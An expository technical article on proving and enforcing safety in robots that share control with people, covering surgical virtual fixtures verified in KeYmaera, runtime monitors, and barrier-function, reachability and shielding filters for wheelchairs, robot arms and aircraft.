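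The surgeon and the robot hold the tool together. A sensor measures the force the surgeon applies, and the robot moves the tool in response. Before the operation, the surgeon encloses the permitted region with flat planes called virtual fixtures. Each plane is infinite and has a safe side, and the tool may move only where all the safe sides overlap. In *Haptic Virtual Fixtures for Robot-Assisted Manipulation*, Abbott, Marayong and Okamura call such boundaries forbidden-region virtual fixtures. Guidance virtual fixtures instead help a tool follow a path.

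The robot converts force into velocity:

v = K · G · f

Here f is the surgeon's force and v is the tool's velocity. G sets how fast the tool moves for a given force, and K is a damping factor. Far from every boundary, K is 1 and the tool moves freely. In the slow zone, within a distance D of a boundary, K shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance d and reaches 0 at the boundary, so the surgeon feels growing resistance as the tool approaches it.

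In experiments this law kept the tool inside the boundaries, but it also slowed movements away from them. The designers therefore tried subtracting only the part of the velocity that is perpendicular to the boundary:

v_new = v − (1 − d/D)(v · n) n

The normal n is an arrow of length 1, perpendicular to the boundary and pointing to its safe side. The product v · n is the tool's speed in that direction, which is negative when the tool approaches the boundary. If the slow zone is 5 mm deep and the tool is 2 mm from the boundary, the controller removes 60% of the approach speed and leaves sideways movement unchanged. With several boundaries, it applies a correction for each in turn.

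### Writing down the safety property

The controller decides in separate steps while the tool moves continuously. Engineers call such a mixture a hybrid system. Kouskoulas and colleagues described theirs as a hybrid program, which looks like computer code but only defines what the system might do. Nobody runs it. Its notation has seven main elements:

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x := 3 | Set x to 3 |
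| f := ∗ | Give f any value at all |
| ?Q | Continue only if Q is true; otherwise discard this run |
| x′ = v & Q | Let x change at rate v for any length of time, as long as Q stays true |
| a ; b | Run a, then b |
| a ∪ b | Run either a or b |
| a∗ | Repeat a any number of times |

A simple version of the robot has a tool on a straight track, at distance p from a boundary at 0. Its hybrid program, which the safety property calls ctrl, is a loop. In each round, f := ∗ picks the surgeon's force. The tool then moves by one of three equations:

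p′ = G · f, if the force points away from the boundary

p′ = G · f, if the force points toward the boundary and p ≥ D

p′ = G · (p/D) · f, if the force points toward the boundary and p ≤ D

The safety property is then a single line:

p ≥ 0 → [ctrl] p ≥ 0

The square brackets mean "after every possible run of". If the tool starts on the safe side, it is still on the safe side after every run of the program. A run may stop at any moment, so the property covers every moment of the operation. For a plane in space, p ≥ 0 becomes (p − r) · n ≥ 0, where p is now the tip's position and r is any point on the plane.

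The brackets come from differential dynamic logic, which Platzer developed for hybrid systems. The logic has rules for breaking a statement about a large program into statements about its parts. For example, to prove that "a ∪ b" is safe, one proves that a and b are each safe. Proving a loop safe requires induction, so the engineer finds a condition that holds at the start, still holds after each round of the loop, and implies safety. The proof then reduces to ordinary arithmetic with real numbers, which a computer can decide. The theorem prover KeYmaera carries out and checks these steps. It proves the straight-track example automatically once the engineer has supplied the loop condition.

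### The surgeon as an arbitrary force

The program represents the surgeon only by the assignment f := ∗, which means that the theorem must hold for every value the force f could take in every round of the loop. The proof therefore needs neither a probability distribution for the force nor a model of the surgeon's behavior. Its conclusion is the same for an expert and a trainee, and it also covers involuntary movements. In assume-guarantee terms, the proof assumes almost nothing about the operator.

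Engineers can leave the surgeon out this way because the property is about the tool's position and the robot controls the tool's movement. The method would not work for a property such as "the surgeon removes the whole tumour", because an arbitrary force does not guarantee that.

A constant force in each round is still too simple, since a hand's push changes while the tool moves. The full study therefore models the force as changing at a constant rate within each round. This rate can take any value and can differ from one round to the next.

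### The idealised controller

The first model assumed a controller that reacts instantly. In that case one can see why the slow zone works. If the surgeon pushes toward the boundary with a constant force, the tool's speed is proportional to its remaining distance, so the distance shrinks exponentially:

p(t) = p₀ · e^(−G|f|t/D)

An exponential never reaches zero, however large the force. Kouskoulas and colleagues proved the property for one boundary in two dimensions, with a force that changes over time.

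They then tried to extend the model to any number of boundaries, but could not write it down. The controller has to go through a list of boundaries, which requires a loop. The idealised model had placed the controller's decisions inside the equations of motion, where the notation does not allow loops, because a computer would have to finish the whole loop at every instant. The theorem about one boundary was correct, but it assumed an infinitely fast computer.

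### Adding an 18.2-millisecond delay

The real controller could take up to 18.2 milliseconds between decisions. A tool moving at 100 mm per second travels 1.8 mm in that time.

Suppose the slow zone is 1 mm deep and the tool is at its outer edge, heading straight for the boundary at 100 mm per second. The controller does not slow it yet. By the controller's next decision, the tool is 0.8 mm past the boundary. A deeper slow zone would stop this tool but not a faster one, and the model sets no limit on how hard the surgeon can push. Kouskoulas and colleagues note that the controller therefore cannot enforce even one boundary at high tool speeds.

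The remedy was a controller that predicts whether the tool will cross the boundary before the next decision. Because the force changes linearly during each step, the tool's distance from the boundary follows a parabola, which the controller uses to make the prediction. If the tool would cross, the controller slows it just enough to touch the boundary without crossing. In the example, it reduces the speed from 100 mm per second to 55, at which the tool travels 1 mm in 0.0182 seconds.

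The calculation has seven cases. In four, the tool will not reach the boundary during the step, perhaps because the surgeon is already pulling back. In the other three, the robot must intervene. KeYmaera proved this version safe for one boundary, and checking a two-dimensional proof with 1,582 nodes took 19 minutes on a laptop.

When a controller is divided into cases, a safety proof can succeed even if a case is missing. A hybrid program discards any run that fails a test, so if no case applied to some combination of forces, the model would contain no run for that combination, and "every possible run is safe" would still be true. Kouskoulas and colleagues write that the proof would fail if they had missed a case or miscalculated the damping, which is true of a miscalculation but not necessarily of a missed case. Their seven cases do cover every combination of forces, so the theorem is unaffected,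 but an engineer has to check this separately.

### How correcting for one boundary breaks another

The proof failed when there were several boundaries. The designers had already noticed an irregularity in the calculation where boundaries meet at an acute angle, but did not know what effect it would have in practice. The failed proof led to a counterexample.

In a flat cross-section, for example, the first boundary could be a floor and the second a sloping ceiling that meets it at 53 degrees. Their normals are n₁ = (0, 1) and n₂ = (0.8, −0.6). The tool is in the corner between them, and the surgeon pushes it left, out of the permitted region, with velocity (−1, 0).

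The controller checks the floor first. The tool is moving parallel to it, so v · n₁ = 0 and no correction is necessary. For the ceiling, v · n₂ = −0.8, so the controller removes that part of the velocity:

(−1, 0) + 0.8 × (0.8, −0.6) = (−0.36, −0.48)

The tool now slides along the ceiling, but it also moves down through the floor, because the second number is negative. If the surgeon's push would have moved the tool at 100 mm per second, the tool goes through the floor at 48 mm per second and is 0.87 mm below it at the next decision. The correction for the ceiling created this downward motion, since the surgeon's push had no downward part.

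Checking the ceiling first doesn't help, because the controller then ends with (−0.36, 0), which crosses the ceiling. Repeating both corrections multiplies the error by 0.36 each time, so five rounds leave less than 1% of the original speed, but no finite number removes the error completely.

As in the barrier example, each correction is right by itself, but the combination is wrong. Testing would expose this flaw only if someone happened to push the tool into an acute corner.

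### Slowing the tool without turning it

The final design returns to multiplication. For each boundary, the controller calculates a factor between 0 and 1 that would keep the tool on the safe side until the next decision. It then multiplies the whole velocity by the smallest of these factors. In the corner, the factor for the ceiling is 0, so the tool stops.

This works because multiplying the tool's motion by a factor changes how far it moves but not its direction. A smaller factor leaves the tool on the straight line between its starting point and where a larger factor would have taken it. The region inside a set of planes is convex, so if both ends of that line are inside, the whole line is. Slowing the tool for one boundary therefore can't push it through another.

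The drawback of multiplication is that the tool sticks when a surgeon pushes almost parallel to the boundary but very slightly into it, whereas with subtraction it slides along as if the boundary were slippery. The tool can still move freely away from the boundary, which was the designers' original aim. The theorem does not cover whether surgeons can work well with a sticky boundary.

The proof combines ten cases for force feedback, seven for safety and two for deciding whether to apply the extra damping, which gives 140 main branches. The team organised its 156,024 steps with a handwritten script, and a laptop checked them in 70 minutes. The team used an extension of the logic, and a version of the prover called KeYmaeraD, to cover any number of boundary planes at once. Without the extension, they would have needed a new proof whenever a surgeon added a plane.

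### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers any finite number of planes at any angles in three dimensions, any positive gain, and any delay up to the stated maximum. It also covers every force the model can produce. However, the model lets the controller read, at the start of each step, how fast the surgeon's force will change during that step, while a real controller can only measure how the force has changed so far.

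Suppose the tool moves at 10 mm per second for each newton of force and is 0.2 mm from a boundary. The surgeon is pulling it very gently away, so the controller applies no damping. Then the surgeon's hand slips, and the force toward the boundary grows steadily to 5 newtons by the controller's next decision, 18.2 milliseconds later. The tool averages 25 mm per second over that time, travels 0.46 mm and ends about a quarter of a millimetre outside the boundary. In the model, the controller would have had information about the slip in advance.

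One repair would be to limit the tool's speed toward each boundary to the remaining distance divided by 18.2 milliseconds, so that the tool could never cover that distance in one step, whatever the hand did. The limit would have to operate in the fast circuit that converts force into velocity, because the software cannot react between decisions. A designer could instead assume a maximum rate at which a hand can change its force and prepare for the worst case, but this would be a weaker repair because it would bring an assumption about surgeons back into the proof.

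The proof also treats G as a constant. In the real robot, G grows with the force, so that a surgeon can make fine movements with a light push and cross larger distances with a hard one. The tool's path is then no longer a parabola, so the formulas for the seven cases do not apply without modification.

Another assumption is that the controller has the tool's exact position. If the tracking system is off by 1 mm, the tool can be 1 mm past the boundary while the controller calculates that it is safe. Even small errors matter, because the controller often aims to bring the tool exactly to the boundary. Past the boundary, the final model sets the factor to 0 even if the surgeon pulls back toward safety with growing force. The tool never crosses the boundary in the model, but in a patient a slight tracking error could make the instrument freeze just when the surgeon wants to withdraw it.

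The model also leaves out the arm, the fast circuit, the compiled program and the surgeon's choice of planes. Real anatomy is not flat, and in *Anatomical Mesh-Based Virtual Fixtures for Surgical Robots*, Li, Gordon and colleagues (2020) built boundaries from a surface of 989,376 triangles and updated them 180 times per second. Such a surface can curve inward, so the region it encloses may not be convex, and the argument that slowing the tool is always safe no longer holds. They tested their method in simulation and in skull-cutting experiments, where it improved cutting-path accuracy and depth control, but they offered no proof of this kind.

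### Calculating how often the tool would cross

KeYmaera can establish whether the tool could ever cross a boundary, but not how often it would. In *Formal Probabilistic Analysis of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*, Ayub and Hasan (2017) used PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, to verify properties about how likely the tool is to leave the permitted region. They modelled a neurosurgical robot's virtual-fixture algorithm and its surroundings as a Markov chain, in which the system moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. They report insights that an earlier formal analysis had not produced. They also ran the algorithm on a surgical robot called Al-Zahrawi.

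Ayub and Hasan (2018), in *Formal probabilistic analysis of a surgical robot control algorithm*, extended the analysis to cubic, hexagonal and irregular boundaries. The shape matters for the subtractive controller because the slip described above occurs only at acute corners. An irregular shape can have acute corners, but the corners of a cube measure 90 degrees and those of a regular hexagon 120.

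Probabilities help a designer decide how urgent a flaw is, but they require assumptions about how surgeons push, which f := ∗ avoids. In the corner between floor and ceiling, the subtractive controller lets the tool through the floor for about 35% of possible push directions. If every direction were equally likely, that would be the probability of a slip at each step. The true figure could be far higher for a surgeon clearing tissue from that corner, who pushes into it most of the time, while a surgeon who avoids corners might never encounter the problem.

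### From a proved model to a running robot

A proof in KeYmaera is always about a model. Platzer (2019) points out in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* that renaming the file of a bouncing-ball model from "bouncing-ball" to "car" and proving it again does not make any car safer.

Platzer and colleagues developed a method called ModelPlex to connect the two. From a proved model it derives a formula to check while the machine runs, along with a proof that the formula is the right one. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives a simple example. A controller at position p > 0 chooses a velocity v that will apply for a time T. The choice is safe if

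p + T · v > 0

For the surgical tool, a check of this form would compare the remaining distance with the distance the tool could travel in 18.2 milliseconds. The check needs one multiplication and one addition, because the engineers did the difficult reasoning in advance. It also works for any controller, including a neural network that nobody can analyse directly. If a command fails the check, a simpler fallback controller takes over.

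ModelPlex can also check whether the physical system behaves as the model assumes. The bouncing-ball model assumes that the ball loses no energy when it hits the ground, so a real ball fails the check. The check reveals that the model is wrong only after the real system has departed from it, and if that system is moving a scalpel, the departure may itself injure the patient.

Sensors complicate the check, because it can use only measured positions. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors only partly reveal their state. Design-time proofs can also allow for sensor errors. According to KeYmaera's *Case Study* page on the group's robot projects, later proofs about wheeled robots cover both uncertain sensors and imprecise motors, and show how much wider the safety margins must be. The surgical proof could do the same,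 for example by subtracting the largest possible tracking error from every measured distance.

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) applies this combination to Autoware, an open-source program for driving cars. Ishii proved in KeYmaera X, the current version of the prover, that a simplified vehicle reaches its target point within a chosen tolerance. Ishii then recorded Autoware's behaviour in two simulators and checked whether it met the model's assumptions. The vehicle came within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres of its target positions and 0.8 metres per second of its target speeds. The check covers only the recorded runs, but it gives a measured tolerance for how well the model fits.

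### Proving the code itself

A formula proved correct in KeYmaera can still become an incorrect program, because the proof uses exact real numbers and computers round. *Formally Proving Invariant Systemic Properties of Control Programs Using Ghost Code* (2025) calculates the largest possible rounding errors and widens the bounds in the proof to allow for them. VeriPhy, a tool Platzer describes, translates a proved model into machine code through a chain of proofs.

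A compiler can also introduce errors. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (2026) presents CopilotVerifier, a tool for safety monitors written in the Copilot language. Proving a compiler correct for every program is difficult, so CopilotVerifier instead proves that an individual compiled monitor matches its specification.

Rashid (2026), in *LeanSafeHRC*, removes the gap between model and code by making them the same thing. LeanSafeHRC is a safety monitor for people and robots who work together, written in Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. From the distance, speed, contact force and emergency signal, the monitor assigns one of four risk levels, and each level has a response:

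| Risk level | Response |
|---|---|
| Safe | Continue |
| Warning | Reduce speed |
| Danger | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Emergency stop |

Rashid proved that the monitor lets the robot simply continue only when the risk level is "safe", and that it always chooses the mildest response its rules permit. These theorems hold for every setting of the thresholds, even a stopping distance of 1 mm, at which the robot would almost certainly hit the person. Unlike the surgical theorem, which concerns where the tool ends up, they establish that the program follows its rules. Rashid has not yet connected the monitor to a robot or to live sensors, and leaves the choice of thresholds to whoever installs it.

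### Recent work on robots and medical devices

Proofs have become easier to produce since 2013. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes a tool that generates statements for KeYmaera X to prove. Of the 32 statements generated in its case studies, KeYmaera X could prove 27 automatically or with a trivial hint, and an experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) applies language models to proofs of this type. In *Automated Verification of Robot Software Models with Assume-Guarantee Reasoning in Isabelle/HOL* (2026), Yan, Ballenghien and colleagues automated proofs about models of robot control software, including two models of industrial systems. As proofs become easier, more of the work lies in choosing the right model and showing that it matches the machine.

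Proof can work well when the model fits the system closely, as it has on railways. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (2026), on software that serves as a medical device, describes a railway line that opened in October 1998. Its developers replaced unit testing entirely with proof and report no faults since. A train's control software has a narrower task than a surgical robot's, and it does not share control with a passenger.

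Medical proofs have so far often addressed parts of the problem that do not involve a shared tool. *Formalization of Biological Circuit Block Diagrams for formally analyzing Biomedical Control Systems* (Rashid, 2025) develops machine-checked methods for medical control systems that interact physically with people, but its worked example is a dialysis process.

For hand-held surgical robots, measurement is still important evidence. *Active Constraints for Simultaneous Guidance and Safety in Handheld Micromanipulation* (2026) describes an instrument that guides the surgeon's hand while keeping the tip out of forbidden areas. On an artificial task modelled on surgery, it reduced the rate of safety violations more than a hundredfold compared with other methods. Enforcing safety alone made the instrument three times less accurate, and adding guidance restored its accuracy. The experiment included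 real hands, sensors and motors, which the 2013 theorem left out, but a hundredfold reduction does not prove that violations cannot happen.

*SSP* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) combines learned surgical control with a mathematical guarantee. The software changes each command as little as necessary to keep the instrument out of no-go zones. It does this with a control barrier function, which limits how fast the system may approach the edge of its safe region. The commands in this system come from a learned program, but the same kind of correction can be applied to commands from a person's hand.

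## Correcting the operator's command while the robot runs

A safety filter is software that corrects commands while the robot runs. Many times a second, it tests a command against a safety condition, then sends the motors either that command unchanged, if it passes, or the nearest command that does. The input can be the operator's own command or a blend of the operator's and the automation's.

The condition must account for future states as well as the current one. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) explains that an action that breaks no rule now can still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. For example, a wheelchair moving at full speed towards a wall 30 centimetres away has not hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time. The designer therefore needs a safe region, a set of states from which the chair can always remain safe, and the filter must keep the chair inside it.

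### A speed limit that shrinks with distance

A control barrier function describes the safe region with a number h that is positive inside the region and zero at its edge. The filter accepts a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

where α is a positive constant. The chair may approach the edge, but it must approach more slowly the closer it gets.

For a wheelchair driving straight at a wall, h can be the distance to the wall in metres. If the chair's speed toward the wall is v, the distance shrinks at that speed, so dh/dt = −v and the condition becomes

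v ≤ α · h

With α = 0.5 per second, the speed limit is 0.5h. If the user holds the joystick at 1.5 metres per second, the filter leaves the command unchanged at 5 metres from the wall, where the limit is 2.5 metres per second. It cuts the command to 1.0 metres per second at 2 metres and to 0.2 at 0.4 metres. The filter never changes a command to reverse.

If the user never lets go of the joystick, the filter begins to act at 3 metres, and from then on the distance follows h = 3e^(−0.5t), which never reaches zero. The surgical robot's slow zone in the previous section worked for the same reason. But the slow zone damps even gentle pushes toward the boundary, while the filter does not change the command of a wheelchair user approaching at 0.8 metres per second until the last 1.6 metres.

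Under this rule, driving the chair from 3 metres to 10 centimetres from the wall takes 6.8 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds at full speed. A larger α would shorten this time but make the chair brake later and harder.

With several obstacles, the filter solves for the command closest to the operator's that meets all the conditions at once. This avoids the error in the surgical robot's second design, which corrected for one boundary after another and so pushed the tool out through a corner. In that corner, the nearest velocity that keeps the tool within both planes is zero, so such a filter would stop the tool.

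### Braking limits and delay

The derivation assumes that the chair reaches the commanded speed instantly. Suppose instead that it is rolling down a wet ramp, where it can brake at only 0.3 metres per second squared. At 3 metres from the wall it is moving at the limit of 1.5 metres per second, and staying within the limit would require braking at 0.75 metres per second squared. The filter works as designed and orders full braking, but the chair needs 1.5² ÷ (2 × 0.3) = 3.75 metres to stop. It hits the wall at about 0.67 metres per second, even though it started inside the supposedly safe region.

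A better condition compares the distance to the wall with the distance the chair needs to stop:

v · τ + v² / (2a) ≤ h

Here a is the braking rate and τ is the delay before the brakes act, during which the chair is assumed to hold its speed. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, this gives the following speed limits in metres per second:

| Distance to wall | Simple rule, 0.5h | Dry floor, a = 1 | Wet ramp, a = 0.3 |
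|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1.50 | 2.17 | 1.25 |
| 2 m | 1.00 | 1.72 | 1.01 |
| 0.4 m | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

The simple rule is too lax at 3 metres on the ramp and too strict at 0.4 metres on either surface. The new rule fits better, but only if the value of *a* is right. If an engineer set *a* by measuring the brakes on a dry floor, the rule would let the chair travel at 1.5 metres per second until it was 1.6 metres from the wall, which is far too late to start braking on the ramp. Somebody therefore has to keep checking the brakes and floors once the chair is in use.

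Many robots accept commands for acceleration instead of speed. For these, Zhang and Tron (2026), in *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, use a condition with two constants:

d²h/dt² ≥ −k₁ · h − k₂ · dh/dt

The constant k₁ weights the remaining distance and k₂ the speed of approach. With k₁ = 0.5 and k₂ = 1.5, a chair 2 metres from the wall and moving at 1.5 metres per second must brake at 1.25 metres per second squared. If it can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, no available command meets the condition, even though the chair could still stop within 1.13 metres. The mathematical guarantee holds only where the motors can carry out a command that meets the condition. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), a standard introduction to the method, therefore treats motor limits as a separate problem.

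### Computing the largest safe region

With barrier functions, an engineer usually has to guess a suitable h, and a cautious guess excludes states that are in fact safe. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which takes its name from an equation in physics, computes the largest possible safe region instead. It assigns each state x a value V(x), the smallest safety margin the robot will ever have if it does its best from now on:

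V(x) = min { g(x), max over u of V(next state after u) }

Here g(x) is the current margin, such as the distance to the wall, and u is a command. If V is zero or more, the robot can stay safe for ever. For the wheelchair with no delay, V is the distance left after braking as hard as possible, h − v²/(2a). At 2 metres from the wall and 1.5 metres per second on the dry floor, V is 0.875 metres.

Few robots have such a simple formula, so a computer calculates V on a grid of states (*A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, 2026). *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at about six state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, six variables require a trillion points. A wheelchair's position, heading, speed and rate of turn make five variables, and the position and velocity of a single pedestrian add four more.

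For larger problems, researchers estimate V with a trained neural network. Oh and colleagues did this for a racing simulator in which the filter receives 133 measurements, and training took more than three weeks. The guarantee then depends on the network's accuracy, which they tested but did not prove.

A designer can use V in two ways. A last-resort filter leaves the operator in full control until V reaches zero, then switches to the safest command. A smoother filter requires each command to preserve at least a fixed share of V. If the share is 90%, a command may use at most 10% of the remaining margin in one step, so the filter makes small corrections early. When V is exact, both filters keep the robot inside the same region, but they feel very different to the operator.

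### Shielding with a backup manoeuvre

Shielding checks each command by simulation instead of computing a safe region in advance. Before the robot carries out a command, the shield simulates one step of it followed by a backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a halt. If the simulated robot comes to rest without a collision, the shield allows the command. Otherwise the robot carries out the backup manoeuvre, which the shield already found safe one step earlier.

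The three methods intervene at different distances from the wall. Suppose the wheelchair approaches at 1.5 metres per second on a dry floor, with no delay. The simple barrier rule begins to slow it at 3 metres. The last-resort filter does nothing until 1.13 metres, then brakes fully. A shield that checks ten times a second and uses full braking as its backup acts at about 1.28 metres. If the backup brakes at only 0.5 metres per second squared, which is easier on a frail passenger, the shield has to act at 2.4 metres.

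*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three variants of these filters by their "filter-inactive sets", the states in which each one leaves the operator's command unchanged. A related method, the predictive safety filter, plans a new short escape route at every step instead of using one fixed manoeuvre.

Other people make the simulation harder, because the shield has to predict them too. If it allows for anything a pedestrian could possibly do, the wheelchair may never enter a busy corridor. Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, propose a weaker guarantee that they call "safety modulo fault". It holds for every person who meets three assumptions:

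- The person puts avoiding a collision above every other goal.
- The person allows for the possibility that the robot will carry out its backup manoeuvre, for example by braking in a straight line.
- A person who can no longer be sure of avoiding a collision takes one of a set of evasive actions. In the driving experiments, this meant braking at no less than a set rate while steering up to 18 degrees either way.

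The shield calculates every position the two parties could reach if the robot carries out its backup plan and the person takes any of the evasive actions. It passes the robot's command only if none of these positions is a collision and both parties end up at rest. "Fault" here means only that a party's behaviour fell outside the assumptions, not that the party is to blame.

Suppose a wheelchair moving at 1.5 metres per second and a pedestrian walking at 1.4 are heading toward each other, 3 metres apart. If both brake at 1 metre per second squared, they need a combined 2.1 metres to stop, so the shield lets the chair continue. If the chair then brakes but the pedestrian is reading a phone and keeps walking, they collide just before the chair stops. This does not violate the shield's guarantee, which assumes that both brake.

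Inala and colleagues tested the shield in simulated merging, crossing and left-turn tasks, on a robot car whose controller ignored people. With simulated people, the shielded car had no collisions and reached its goal faster than a car with a conventional collision-avoiding planner. Eighteen real people then controlled the other vehicle by keyboard. They were told to put safety first but try to arrive before the robot. The shielded car was still faster than the car with the planner, but somewhat less safe. Inala and colleagues had tuned the assumed evasive actions as aggressively as the simulated people allowed, and they suggest more cautious settings based on data from real drivers. They nevertheless write that the method ensures safety for real humans, which this result does not support.

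In shared control, these assumptions cover the pedestrian but not the wheelchair's user, because the shield can override any joystick command. The shield also needs a backup manoeuvre that is safe at the robot's current location. For example, one version of the shielded car drove on through an intersection before stopping, to avoid blocking it.

### Filtering after the blend

BarrierIK, by Guler and colleagues, catches unsafe blends by adding a barrier condition to the solver that computes the arm's joint angles. For each obstacle, h is the distance to the nearest part of the arm minus a safety margin. The condition therefore protects the elbow as well as the gripper, although the operator steers only the gripper.

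The experiments compared BarrierIK with a solver that ignored obstacles and one that penalized closeness to them but could accept a higher penalty to follow the path more accurately. The first experiment involved no people. A simulated arm followed fixed paths, and the results are averages over 40 trials. In the shelf task, the arm reached through four openings in a frame, along a path designed to clip the edges. In the other task, three cylinders moved slowly back and forth near the tool.

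| Average result | Ignores obstacles | Penalty | BarrierIK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, shelf | 44.1 | 19.3 | 16.8 |
| Collisions, moving cylinders | 13.4 | 1.55 | 2.05 |
| Joint jerk, shelf (rad/s³) | 48.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |
| Joint jerk, moving cylinders (rad/s³) | 45.6 | 33.6 | 54.5 |

Contacts were shorter and shallower with BarrierIK than with the penalty, but they still happened, and with moving cylinders BarrierIK had slightly more of them. A barrier condition guarantees safety when the filter acts continuously and solves the problem exactly, but BarrierIK moves the arm in small jumps, and its solver approximates curved constraints with straight lines and tolerates small errors. It also ignores how fast the obstacles are moving. The joints also moved more jerkily with BarrierIK because the arm had to make detours.

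In the second experiment, ten people used virtual-reality controllers to steer a simulated arm and put three cubes in a basket amid clutter. Each person tried all three solvers with and without blended assistance, five times per combination, for 300 trials. A trial failed if it exceeded three minutes or had more than five collisions.

About 80% of trials succeeded in most combinations. Assistance increased collisions when the solver ignored obstacles or only penalised closeness to them. Among the assisted combinations, the one with BarrierIK had the fewest collisions, but people had fewer still when they used BarrierIK without assistance. Participants' first choices split between assistance with BarrierIK and control with neither assistance nor obstacle avoidance. With only ten participants, the combined ratings of workload, control and safety did not differ significantly, and Guler and colleagues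 describe the collision results as trends. These tentative trends support using BarrierIK more than they support adding assistance.

### When faulty assistance moves its own limit

A filter can also restrict the automation and leave the operator's command untouched. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026) studies an aircraft in which the pilot's and the automation's commands are added together. The filter adjusts the automation's command to keep the pilot's workload between two bounds. Uzun and Yildiz define workload as the square of the pilot's command plus the square of its rate of change. They include a lower bound because a pilot with too little to do may lose track of the situation. Switching the assistance off always satisfies the filter, so a permissible command always exists.

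In an earlier version, the software calculated the bounds from the aircraft's current state. This allowed safety drift, in which the assistance moves the limit meant to restrain it. Suppose a fault makes the automation push the nose further and further off target. The pilot pushes back, the aircraft's state changes, and the bounds move with it. The workload then stays inside the bounds, so the filter keeps admitting the faulty command.

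To prevent it, Uzun and Yildiz run a second, simulated aircraft that a model pilot flies without assistance. The software calculates the workload bounds from this simulated aircraft, which a fault in the automation cannot affect. A further barrier keeps the real aircraft close to the simulated one. They proved that, in their model, the workload stays within the bounds whatever the automation does.

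They then simulated an F-16 whose pilot tries to follow a changing pitch angle. The table shows how much the tracking error changed compared with the pilot flying alone:

| Assistance | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Working properly | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Steadily growing error | +13.8% | +0.9% |
| Frozen at one value | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| Reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% |
| Amplified 35 times | +76.7% | −13.3% |

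The filter contained all four faults, but it also removed more than half of the benefit of assistance that worked properly. The result also depends heavily on the pilot model, a linear equation with fixed constants. The "real" pilot in the simulation followed the same equation, and the software had the pilot's exact target pitch angle. A tired pilot, or one who changes plans, would drift away from the simulated aircraft for reasons unrelated to the automation, and the filter might then cut assistance just when the pilot needs it.

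### Filters around learned policies

A filter tests only the final command, so it can also guard a learned policy, a program trained from data to choose a robot's actions. *SAPS* (2026) blends an operator's commands with the output of a pretrained vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions in words into movements. The method does not need access to the network's internals or infer the operator's intent. As with BarrierIK, a filter should come after the blending step.

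Some accidents, such as spills, are hard to express as a distance. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a robot that handles an open bag of sweets. A learned model predicts what will happen after the next command, and a safety filter applies Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to the model's internal representation of the scene. Without the filter, a person steering the robot could grip the bag by its base, pull up sharply and spill the sweets. With the filter on, when the person moved the bag from side to side, the filter slowed the motion just enough to prevent a spill. The filter also guarded learned policies. One already careful policy spilled a single sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not seem to make a safe policy worse.

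Learned filters often intervene late. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) traces this to training labels that distinguish only "safe" from "failed". With these labels, the estimated margin barely changes until failure is close, so the filter cannot rank two commands that are both still safe. Training on a graded margin gives it earlier warning. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) studies cars that people drive at the limits of tyre grip. It instead generates training examples along the boundary between safe and unsafe states, where filter errors matter most.

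### How much control operators lose

Operators may object that a filter frustrates or overrules them when they know better. For example, a wheelchair user may need to push open a swing door with the footrest, but under the rule v ≤ 0.5h the chair never reaches the door. The designer could change the rule to v ≤ 0.1 + 0.5h, which allows contact at up to 10 centimetres per second, but only if the designer has foreseen that users will need to push doors open.

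To measure how restrictive a shared controller is, Zhou and Hauser, in *CPI*, propose three quantities. Conservativeness is the share of usable states that the controller puts out of the operator's reach:

C = 1 − vol(R_c ∩ S) / vol(R ∩ S)

Here R is the set of states the robot could reach without the controller, R_c is the set it can reach with the controller, and S is the set from which it can still get to safety. The function vol measures the size of a set. Permissiveness measures how much of the edge of the operator's reachable region lies where the robot can no longer get to safety. Intervention is the average squared difference between what the operator commands and what the robot does.

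For the wheelchair on a dry floor with no delay, the simple rule v ≤ 0.5h excludes 43% of the safe combinations of speed and distance, so C = 0.43. This figure covers forward speeds up to 1.5 metres per second within 3 metres of the wall. A last-resort filter with an exact V would have C = 0.

Zhou and Hauser calculated the measures for a simulated cart that balances a pole. One controller that planned 5 steps ahead had a conservativeness of 0.99, meaning the user could do almost nothing. When it planned 20 steps ahead, the figure fell to 0.07. Permissiveness was zero in both cases, so the user gained freedom without any loss of safety. Intervention fell only from 0.40 to 0.32, but it fell to 0.24 when the controller knew the user's future commands. Much of the frustration may therefore come from short planning and poor prediction, which engineers can improve without weakening the safety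 condition.

The largest test with people is Oh and colleagues' study of 83 drivers in a racing simulator. One group drove with a last-resort filter, one with a smooth filter and one with no filter, and arrows on the screen showed any corrections. Each driver drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes in the assigned condition, and five more without help.

Drivers with the smooth filter left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers and were more satisfied. The smooth filter intervened during 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter, but its average correction was smaller, at 0.184 against 0.305 on the study's scale. Drivers felt significantly more in control with the smooth filter's frequent, small corrections than with the last-resort filter's less frequent, larger ones, so how often a filter intervenes is a poor measure of lost authority.

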